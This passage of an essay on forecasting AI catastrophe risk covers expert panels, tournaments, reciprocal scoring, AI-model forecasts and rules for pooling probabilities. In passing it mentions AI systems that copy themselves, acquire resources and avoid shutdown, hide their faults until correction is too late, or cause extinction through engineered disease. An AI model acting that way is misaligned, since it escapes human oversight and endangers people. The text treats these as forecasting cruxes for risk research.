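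Practice has improved since then. Superforecasters have discussed Carlsmith's premises as a team, tournaments have brought specialists and generalists together to exchange arguments, and SaferAI has published a full IDEA study with the experts' reasons. But the estimates that drew the most attention in September 2026 were still individual opinions, and even the more careful studies have recorded experts' numbers and reasons much better than the weight each expert gave to each reason.

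### A procedure for contested arguments

A panel could fill that gap by combining parts of these procedures. It first needs an exact definition of the event, a deadline and a single response format for everyone. It can then work in four steps:

1. **Collect considerations.** Members anonymously submit reasons on both sides, along with any replies they know. The facilitator merges duplicates and notes which reasons overlap. Nobody sees anyone else's estimate at this stage.
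2. **Grade them privately.** For each consideration, members say how many times higher or lower their odds of catastrophe are because of it. Those who have known an argument for years can ask themselves how their odds would change if they learned that it was worthless. Members also record a first overall estimate.
3. **Discuss the largest differences.** The facilitator compares the grades and puts the widest disagreements first. Before defending a grade, each side explains what it takes the consideration to mean.
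4. **Estimate.** Members privately grade the considerations again and give a lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability. As with Carlsmith's premises, they explain any large gap between their best estimate and the figure that their grades imply.

Suppose two members would both start at 1% without any of the considerations below, and give these grades:

| Consideration | Elena | Farid | Ratio between them |
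|---|---|---|---|
| Competition tempts developers to cut corners | × 2 | × 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Developers have no fully reliable way to control AI | × 4 | × 2 | 2 |
| Early failures would prompt people to fix the problem | × 0.8 | × 0.1 | 8 |
| **Resulting probability** | **6.1%** | **0.3%** | |

If the considerations do not overlap, Farid's and Elena's odds differ by a factor of about 21. The third consideration, early failures, accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gap in log-odds, so the panel should spend most of its time there. Farid may be thinking of small accidents while Elena is thinking of a system that hides its faults until it is too late to correct them, in which case the panel can divide the consideration in two. If they mean the same thing and still disagree, the panel will have measured a real difference in weight.

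With 12 considerations, each member would give about 30 numbers over two rounds, far fewer than the 400 in the ransomware study. An organiser could test whether the grading is worth even that effort by randomly assigning experts to panels with or without grading, asking both kinds of panel questions that will resolve within a year, and comparing the accuracy of their forecasts.

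## What happened when experts exchanged arguments

If experts disagree about catastrophe mainly because each side has missed the other's best arguments, their estimates should converge after they debate. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this between June and October 2022 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament put specialists and superforecasters into teams, asked them 59 questions about long-run threats to humanity, and offered them money for persuading one another.

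The tournament had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. (A summary of the AI results by Rose Hadshar and the institute has these two figures the other way round, but it also reports answers from 88 superforecasters, so the larger figure must be theirs.)

According to *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. The organisers next merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and finally showed every team the other teams' forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts at each stage and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. They could win prizes for accuracy on questions due to be resolved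 in 2024 and 2030, for good written arguments, and for predicting what other participants would say about more distant dates.

These were the final median forecasts for AI, where "catastrophe" means more than 10% of humans dying within five years and "extinction" means fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI catastrophe:** AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
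| **AI catastrophe:** superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| **AI extinction:** AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| **AI extinction:** superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters is largest for 2100 when measured in percentage points and for 2030 when measured as a ratio. The experts' figure for catastrophe is 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and less than six times for 2100. The 2030 ratio is less reliable, because people's answers about very small risks depend heavily on the response format.

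The groups were also further apart on AI than on any other risk, and closest on nuclear war. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe of any kind by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Some of the disagreement about AI therefore comes from something not specific to AI, perhaps a general view of how fragile civilisation is or a habit of choosing higher numbers.

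The two groups did agree about priorities. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when dividing $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks, and only in the survey after the tournament. A funder with a little extra money would have received the same advice from both groups without needing to settle whether the chance of extinction was 3% or 0.38%.

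### Four months with little movement

Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger and colleagues report in their 2025 journal paper on the tournament that neither side materially changed the other's views.

Some of this may be due to the format. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. They also recalled working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One said they had never changed their mind in a comment thread and had wanted to set up calls. Another suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn.

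The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement had long regarded AI as a leading danger. According to another commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the experts who stayed took such risks most seriously, their median of 3% may be higher than a broader group of AI experts would have given.

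The teams' written summaries show that both sides knew the main considerations. Those who doubted that AI could cause extinction wrote that the logistics would be extremely hard and that an AI would gain little from hunting down people in remote places. Those who took the danger seriously replied that an AI could use many possible means, such as engineered diseases, and might need to succeed only once. The teams also argued about whether an AI would have any reason to do harm and whether people would put it in charge of critical systems.

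The superforecasters may simply have expected advanced AI to arrive later. After the tournament, the organisers tested this explanation by asking participants to assume that advanced AI would arrive by 2070.

| Median chance of human extinction from AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AI can cheaply replace human labour by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
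| By 2100, if world output grows more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, on the same growth assumption | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The gap between the groups is smaller on the assumption that advanced AI arrives, but it doesn't close, so they also disagreed about what would happen afterwards. Extending the deadline to 2200 narrows it further, which suggests they differed partly about how quickly a disaster would follow. These are rough indications, since at most 23 AI experts answered and the later questions did not define extinction.

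### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller study on AI, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, or by other effective altruists. Over eight weeks, the two groups read background material and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

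Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The study used the term for extinction or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people, or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%.

The gap shrank by about a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds, because going from 25% to 20% is a modest change in the odds. Even the 8% figure overstates the effect of the discussion, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, a language model that came out just before the study began.

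Rosenberg and colleagues considered several explanations for the remaining gap and found moderate evidence against two of them, lack of effort and misunderstanding. Participants worked for 25 to 100 hours, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The two sides still disagreed even though each knew the other's considerations. This matters for pooling because discussion is usually defended as a way to spread considerations to people who lack them.

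The groups also looked for cruxes, meaning questions, mostly to be settled by 2030, whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A yes would make the sceptics more worried, while a no would reassure the concerned because several more years of progress would have passed without those abilities appearing. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

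A crux can matter a good deal to one person's estimate without reducing the disagreement between two people. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks some warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. If it appears, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.4%, and otherwise it falls to 0.4%. At least half of the participants in each group had a crux roughly this informative or better, but the two groups mostly had different ones. The sceptics would change their estimates if they saw lethal technologies or an AI that actually sought power, while the concerned participants would change theirs depending on how research on controlling AI turned out.

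Over a longer period, the groups' forecasts were surprisingly close. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance and the concerned a 40% chance of a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, which also included a halving of the population or widespread misery. They differed more on timing, as the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

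The choice of outcome therefore creates much of the disagreement. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary made a related complaint about the report's arguments that extinction is unlikely. This reader otherwise agreed with the concerned group but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome of some kind. A panel could count someone with this view as a moderate if it asked only about extinction by 2100, but as a pessimist if it asked about all severe harm.

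### Trust in long arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences that went beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others, as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to give weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics tended to consider of little use for forecasting.

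This disagreement is about how much weight to give a whole type of argument. Someone who distrusts multi-step theory will discount every argument that relies on it. Someone who thinks, as in the earlier example, that people find persuasive cases three times as often for real dangers as for unreal ones will give such a case a likelihood ratio of 3. A sceptic who thinks clever people find them almost as often for unreal dangers might give it a ratio of 9/8, which would barely change their estimate. The two could differ this much even if they agreed on every step of the argument.

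If these two people graded a list of arguments about AI, the sceptic's grades would all be lower because the sceptic distrusts the arguments. Adjusting those grades upwards, as one might for Fischer's weightlifter, who uses the scale differently and calls most things light, would erase a genuine opinion. The benchmarks described earlier can separate the two cases. Someone who uses the labels differently will mark down a medical test of known accuracy as much as an argument about AI, while someone who distrusts the argument will still grade the test correctly.

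But distrust cannot explain the whole gap, as Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments shows. Suppose, for illustration, that the case for existential catastrophe implies a 40% risk by 2100 if it is sound, and that the risk is otherwise 0.1%. Someone who gives the case a 50% chance of being sound arrives at about 20%, the concerned group's final figure. Someone who gives it only a 5% chance arrives at 2.1%, still far above the sceptics' 0.12%. To arrive at 0.12%, someone would have to give it about a one in 2,000 chance. Few people could be that sure that an argument is wrong merely because it is theoretical.

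So the sceptics must also have thought that even a sound argument would not imply anything like a 40% risk this century. Their other answers support this. They expected AI to take much longer to surpass humans in everything that matters, thought that killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and trusted society more to respond to the danger. A panel could make progress on those beliefs one at a time. The general distrust of theory is harder to argue with, but a panel could at least check how often past multi-step theoretical warnings turned out to be right.

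For both groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect trusted peers to move only if surprising evidence appears, though they say simple deference may also play a part. Either way, the judgements of 11 people who watch one another for cues are not independent, which should worry anyone who hopes to pool them.

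### Scoring forecasters against one another

A prize for accuracy in 2100 would not motivate forecasters in 2022, so for distant questions the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that cannot be resolved for decades, or ever. The organiser divides forecasters with good records into two separate groups, asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast, and gives larger prizes for closer predictions.

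The hope is that trying to guess what other careful people will say makes a person work out what is true. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three give the same answer. If all three expect the others to make no effort, they can all answer zero and win. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the serious modelling, and everyone believes that it leads to 500 million, the other two must do the modelling too.

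The second of those beliefs is the weak point for AI, because it requires forecasters to expect careful people to reach the same answer. In the tournament, careful people worked for months and still disagreed widely. A pessimist who has studied the question thoroughly and knows that most of the other group are optimists maximises the prize by writing down the optimists' number.

Karger and colleagues recognised that the method could fail in several ways. Forecasters who think the other group is biased might copy the bias, though the organiser can reduce this risk by recruiting people with good records. Forecasters might also leave out information that only they have. The proposed remedy is to use large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all 50 miss it is only 0.5%. This works for facts but less well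 for judgements of an argument's strength, which a person cannot look up.

In the method's first trial, forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those rewarded for being right, and both groups were more accurate than a third with no such incentive. Highly accurate forecasters then used the method to rank 13 American policies by their effect on deaths from COVID-19. But the first trial needed questions with known answers, so it couldn't test the method on questions that have none.

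In the tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted those of both groups. Those who predicted others best thought AI less dangerous.

| Median estimate for 2100 | AI catastrophe | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters in the top fifth at predicting others (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| AI experts in the top fifth at predicting others (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

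The lower figures therefore deserve more weight if skill at predicting opinion is a sign of skill at predicting events. The institute considers this link plausible, and some evidence connects reciprocal scores with accuracy on short-range questions. Hadshar warns that there is too little evidence to say whether the link holds for long-range questions.

This pattern would also be likely even if nobody had any skill, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose three forecasters believe that a risk is 1%, 2% and 30%, and each predicts that the group's median will match their own view. The median is 2%, so the first is off by one percentage point, the second is exactly right and the third is off by 28. The third scores worst only because their estimate is far from the middle. When most estimates are low and none can fall below zero, the people far from the middle are nearly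 all pessimists. In a group of pessimists, the same scoring would favour high estimates.

The details of the tournament fit this explanation fairly well. The superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, but they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may just know what each other thinks. Only five experts were in the top fifth, so one or two unusual people could also have changed the experts' result considerably.

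### Why arguments did not settle it

Karger and colleagues suggest in the journal paper that months of argument had so little effect because participants had limited rationality and looked for evidence that confirmed their views, rather than sifting it methodically as ideal Bayesians would. Participants may have done this more freely when it would take longer for their forecasts to be proved wrong. The main evidence is that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range estimates would be.

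This evidence has another possible explanation. Many people who worry about AI think the danger will come from systems much more capable than today's, so their forecasts should look ordinary for the next two years and unusual for 2100, even if nobody is avoiding embarrassment. The overestimates are better evidence of a misjudgement, but it was a misjudgement of what others thought, and these people could still be right about AI.

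Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, so a superforecaster who says 0.38% is as safe from embarrassment as an expert who says 3%. If confirmation bias kept the pessimists from moving down, it could equally have kept the optimists from moving up. The explanation is therefore a reason to trust both groups less, but not to prefer either figure.

### Thirty-eight questions with answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers (the 172 counts different dates as separate questions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated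 members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked around the third percentile of the tournament.

Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two very simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Taking the median of people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

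Superforecasters and experts tied overall, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters were further off on AI. Across four measures of AI progress, they gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from experts. One such outcome came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Experts were further off on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

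In these examples, the experts expected faster change in both AI and hydrogen, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. The sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly is therefore a reasonable rule across many subjects, but it failed for AI, the subject that mattered most to this panel.

The experts' probability for each of the four AI outcomes was between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. Someone who is unsure which group to trust on AI progress should update towards the experts, by a ratio that is probably much nearer to that of a single question than to the product of all four, which is about 65 to 1. Multiplying the ratios would require the outcomes to be independent pieces of evidence, and all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models.

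More recent results support the same conclusion. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Just that summer, top human and AI forecasters had given AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem during the year, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

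When an event that forecasters gave a 5% chance happens, it proves little, because well-calibrated forecasters should see this one time in twenty. A run of surprises in the same direction is more serious, although the surprises are not fully independent. Todd also notes that most of the cautious forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

### What this says about 2100

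The institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 questions and views about long-run risks, so neither the pessimists nor the optimists can claim that the better forecasters agree with them. The test was limited because few of the questions were about AI, and the most accurate forecaster of hydrogen prices may not be the best judge of an argument about AI.

A forecasting record on AI progress does not settle the main dispute either. The sceptics in the 2023 study already gave a 90% chance to very capable AI by 2100, so faster progress would bring forward something they already thought likely. It should change their risk estimates mainly by changing their other beliefs, such as that AI would not displace humans until 2450 or that society would have plenty of time to respond. A correct forecast of benchmark scores gives little guidance on whether an AI would pursue goals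 that lead to extinction, or whether it could succeed.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including some on AI and on whether a nuclear weapon has caused significant casualties. The results will show whether people who forecast well over two years also forecast well over eight, but the end of the century will still be 70 years away. In an earlier paper, Karger and colleagues accepted that methods like theirs might improve forecasts only one to five years ahead, and argued that this would still be worthwhile.

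### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now repeatedly questions many of the same kinds of people through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The expert estimate of a 2% chance of AI catastrophe by 2050 comes from LEAP. For 2100, the institute reports a median expert estimate of 5%. The same experts gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe from any source by then.

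The tournament's AI experts had given a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. LEAP has different members and asked about a catastrophe that AI directly causes, so the difference between the two forecasts doesn't show that experts became calmer while AI advanced faster than they expected. The way each panel recruited its members could account for much of the difference, since so many of the tournament's experts came from a movement that worries about AI.

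LEAP asked the same people in its first and eighth rounds how large they expected AI's effect on society to be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely answer rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common answer changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". Events seem to have changed both groups' views on this question, whereas months of argument had barely changed forecasters' views on extinction. This fits the sceptics' statement in 2023 that demonstrations would influence them more than theory.

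One LEAP question asked members to predict the panel's own views. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after a reader pointed out an error concerning this question, according to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. A prediction of opinion is not the same as a probability that the answer is true, because someone may expect 30% of a panel to choose an answer while giving that answer a very different probability of being true.

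### Forecasts by AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), launched in September 2026, replaces the human panel with AI models. It uses the four highest-scoring models on an index of general ability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Every week, each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. AIRO then takes the median, giving all four models equal weight.

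| Chance of an AI catastrophe | AIRO (four models) | LEAP (AI experts) |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so those two must add up to 12%. Neither can be above 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Three of the models were therefore fairly close together, while Opus 5 was near the human experts. If the other models had made forecasts similar to Opus 5's, AIRO's headline figure would have been close to LEAP's.

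The case for giving weight to the models' forecasts is that they predict ordinary events well. In July 2026, one of the models matched superforecasters on the institute's test. In a Metaculus forecasting competition that summer, a team of the ten best AI forecasters finished almost level with ten professionals. But Alexander points out that AI forecasters, like human ones, keep underestimating progress in AI. This could affect the risk estimates, because each model's forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4 when it assumed faster AI progress over the next six months than the model rated likely.

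The four models' forecasts are less independent than those of four experts who had never met, because the models come from only two companies and, like Lorenz and Fritz's simulated panellists, were trained on much of the same text. If, for illustration, their errors had a correlation of 0.8, averaging all four forecasts would reduce the error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts. Shared training text may therefore explain why three forecasts for 2050 are close.

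Adding more models would not necessarily help. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the Metaculus competition, a team of all 274 AI forecasters lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question, while a team of the best ten lost by 0.3. Much of that difference is probably because the other 264 were less skilled, so it does not measure how far the models share errors. The institute could test for shared errors by checking whether the four models tend to miss in the same direction on resolved questions, and whether they still agree about catastrophe when they cannot search the web.

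The second check would also show how far AIRO is independent of the human panels. The estimates from LEAP, Carlsmith and the tournament are all online. A model that reads them before answering may be evaluating the same arguments, or it may be adjusting a number it found. If the human and AI estimates converge over the next few years, that wouldn't show that the two methods confirm each other until someone has ruled out that the models copied the experts.

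## Rules for pooling probabilities

At the start of the 2023 study of AI risk, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. Suppose a government needs one estimate from two experts it trusts equally, Hugo (0.1%) and Grace (25%). Standard pooling rules give answers from 0.03% to 12.6%.

The choice of rule often matters much less than it does for Grace's and Hugo's estimates. For example, four estimates of the annual chance of nuclear war are 0.39%, 0.40%, 1.40% and 2.21%. Their average is 1.1%, and the main alternative to averaging gives 0.84%. These results are close because the highest estimate is less than six times the lowest, whereas Grace's is 250 times Hugo's.

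### Averaging the probabilities

Linear pooling takes the average of the probabilities:

(0.1% + 25%) / 2 = 12.55%, or about 12.6%

The two experts need not count equally. An organiser can use any weights that add up to 1, including Cooke's performance weights.

The average of two experts' probabilities is exactly right if only one expert is right and each is equally likely to be that one. If a coin toss decides whether you face a risk of 0.1% or 25%, your overall risk is 12.55%. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay that defends this rule, describes someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and has no idea which to trust. The average is then 5.5%.

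An average of annual risks cannot simply be compounded over several years. If Hugo meant 0.1% a year and Grace 25% a year, the average would be 12.55% a year, which compounds to 74% over ten years. But Hugo's figure implies a 1% risk over ten years and Grace's implies 94%, which average 48%. Compounding the average overstates the risk because every year without a catastrophe is evidence that Hugo was right, so the pooled annual risk should fall over time.

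### Averaging the log-odds

Logarithmic pooling, also called geometric pooling, averages the experts' log-odds. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of their odds. Hugo's odds are 1/999 and Grace's are 1/3, so we multiply them and take the square root:

√(1/999 × 1/3) = 0.0183

Dividing 0.0183 by 1.0183 converts these odds to a probability of 1.8%. In base-10 log-odds, Hugo's estimate is −3.00 and Grace's is −0.48, and the average is −1.74. With *n* experts, we multiply all the odds and take the *n*th root.

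*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) notes that this rule can be read as averaging the experts' evidence. Averaging makes sense if both experts are estimating the same correct answer and each one's log-odds are equally likely to be too high or too low, because the errors then tend to cancel.

### Multiplying the evidence

Neither kind of average can produce a result outside the range of the experts' estimates. Yet if Hugo and Grace had separate evidence, a person who knew all of it might reasonably end up more confident than either of them. Multiplicative pooling allows for this. It assumes that the experts started from the same prior and then each learned something different:

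pooled odds = Hugo's odds × Grace's odds / prior odds

The division is there because both experts' odds already include the prior, which should count only once. The prior makes a large difference to the result:

| Shared prior | Calculation | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (odds of 1) | 1/999 × 1/3 = 0.00033 | 0.03% |
| 1% (odds of 1/99) | 1/999 × 1/3 × 99 = 0.033 | 3.2% |

If both experts started at 50%, both have found evidence against a catastrophe, and their combined evidence is stronger than either's alone. If they started at 1%, Grace's evidence has multiplied the odds by 33 and Hugo's has divided them by about 10. The combined evidence multiplies the odds by 3.3, which raises the probability from 1% to 3.2%.

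### Tests that separate the rules

Statisticians have tried to choose between the rules by listing properties that a good rule should have. Christian Genest and James Zidek published the classic review in 1986, and *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) gives a more recent account.

One such property is agreement with marginal probabilities. A panel should get the same answer whether it pools the experts' probabilities for a broad event directly or pools their probabilities for each of its separate parts and adds the results. Suppose the experts also estimate the probability of catastrophe from other causes, and at most one catastrophe will happen. Pooling their probabilities for a catastrophe from any cause should then give the same answer as pooling their probabilities for each cause and adding the results.

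| | From AI | From another cause | From any cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 25% | 0.1% | 25.1% |
| Hugo | 0.1% | 25% | 25.1% |
| Average | 12.55% | 12.55% | 25.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds, column by column | 1.8% | 1.8% | 25.1% |

Unlike the averages, the geometric results do not add up. The full definition of geometric pooling avoids this contradiction by treating AI catastrophe, other catastrophe and no catastrophe as three outcomes. It takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The total risk then comes out at about 4%, even though both experts put it at 25.1%.

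When there are more than two possible outcomes, only linear rules preserve every opinion the experts share and make the pooled probability of each event depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Each expert's weight must also be the same for every event. If a panel gave a virologist extra weight on pandemics and a computer scientist extra weight on AI, the pooled probabilities of all the possible outcomes might not sum to 1.

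Averaging experts' probabilities premise by premise can misstate the probability they give the conjunction, and so can taking medians. Suppose one expert gives two independent premises 90% and 20%, and another gives them 20% and 90%. Both put the conjunction at 18%, but the average for each premise is 55%, which would put the conjunction at 30%. A panel that averages its answers to a list of premises like Carlsmith's should therefore multiply each expert's answers together before averaging.

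Another property, external Bayesianity, requires that if everyone learns the same evidence and agrees on its likelihood ratio, the result is the same whether they update before or after pooling. If a new finding multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 10, for example, Hugo moves from 0.1% to 1% and Grace from 25% to 77%.

| Rule | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 39% | 59% |
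| Geometric mean of odds | 15% | 15% |

With linear pooling, an organiser who wanted a higher figure could withhold the finding until the panel had reported. Geometric pooling removes this opportunity.

The average behaves this way because equal weights don't reflect how well each expert predicted the finding. Suppose the finding had a 50% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance if it is not. Grace would have given it a 16% chance of appearing and Hugo only 5%, so we should now trust Grace more. If we change the weights in proportion to those two chances, to 76% for Grace and 24% for Hugo, the weighted average of their new estimates is 59%, the same as when we average first and then update. The inconsistency appears only if the organiser uses equal weights both before and after the finding.

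*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis using Bayesian Inference* (2022) reports that no formula has both properties, except adopting one expert's opinion. It also reports that the statistician Dennis Lindley, as well as Genest and Zidek, criticised such tests because a pooled probability is not any one person's belief and need not behave like one.

Agreement with marginal probabilities can even be a fault in a pooling rule. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes a man who asks two political scientists he doesn't know whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California, and how likely it is that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. Their answers about extraterrestrials show that one of them deserves no weight on any question, including residence. A rule that uses only the answers about residence discards that information.

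### Very low estimates

If Hugo had said 0.0001%, or one in a million, instead of 0.1%, the average would have fallen only from 12.55% to 12.50%, but the geometric mean of the odds would have given 0.06% instead of 1.8%. An estimate of exactly zero from Hugo would have made the geometric result zero whatever Grace said. The average is more sensitive to high estimates. If Grace had said 50% and Hugo still 0.1%, the average would have doubled to 25%, while the geometric result would have risen to 3.1%.

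Sensitivity to low estimates is an advantage if Hugo has good evidence for one in a million. If one expert has inspected a bridge and found it sound, and another has only heard that bridges of that type sometimes fail, the pooled probability should reflect the difference between the first expert's one in a million and the second's one in a thousand.

For catastrophes, though, very low estimates are the least reliable. A new response format with examples of rare events cut the public's median estimate of extinction risk by a factor of 750,000. If the format shifted Hugo's figure by a factor of only 750, the geometric result would change by a factor of about 27, but the average would hardly change. A panel that uses geometric pooling therefore needs to ask its most optimistic members what evidence distinguishes 0.1% from 0.0001%.

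### The median

Most of the well-known figures for AI risk are medians, including those from the tournament and LEAP. A median does not depend on how far the extreme answers are from the rest, so it protects a panel against careless ones. With an odd number of experts, the median is also the same whether they answer in probabilities, odds or log-odds. If a third expert joined Hugo and Grace and said 2%, the median would be 2% on any of these scales. With only Hugo and Grace, the median is halfway between their answers, which is 12.6% in probabilities and 1.8% in log-odds.

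Suppose nine experts agree with Hugo and one agrees with Grace. The average is 2.6%, the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.18% and the median is 0.1%. The median would be the same if Grace's estimate were only slightly above everyone else's. That is sensible if Grace misread the question, but it could be a serious error if Grace has seen something the others have not.

The median works worst on a divided panel, where it depends mostly on whom the organiser recruited. The 2023 study had 11 people on each side. If all the sceptics had said 0.1% and all the concerned participants 25%, one more sceptic would have made the median 0.1%, and one more concerned participant would have made it 25%. The average would have been 12% in the first case and 13% in the second.

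The medians for separate risks also may not add up to the median for the total risk. Suppose three experts give 5%, 1% and 1% for an AI catastrophe and 1%, 5% and 1% for a catastrophe from another cause. Both medians are 1%, which sum to 2%, but the experts' totals are 6%, 6% and 2%, with a median of 6%.

### Learning from another person's credence

Upco is a rule for revising your own probability after hearing an expert's, rather than finding one probability for the group. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) propose it in *Updating on the Credences of Others*. In the rule's simplest form, you multiply your odds by the expert's.

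In one example from Easwaran and colleagues, two doctors are 97% and 96% confident of the same thing. Averaging would make the more confident doctor less sure after hearing a colleague agree. Upco instead multiplies their odds, about 32 and 24, to get about 770, which puts both doctors at 99.9%. Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy. The increase makes sense because it would be very surprising for two reliable doctors with separate grounds both to be wrong.

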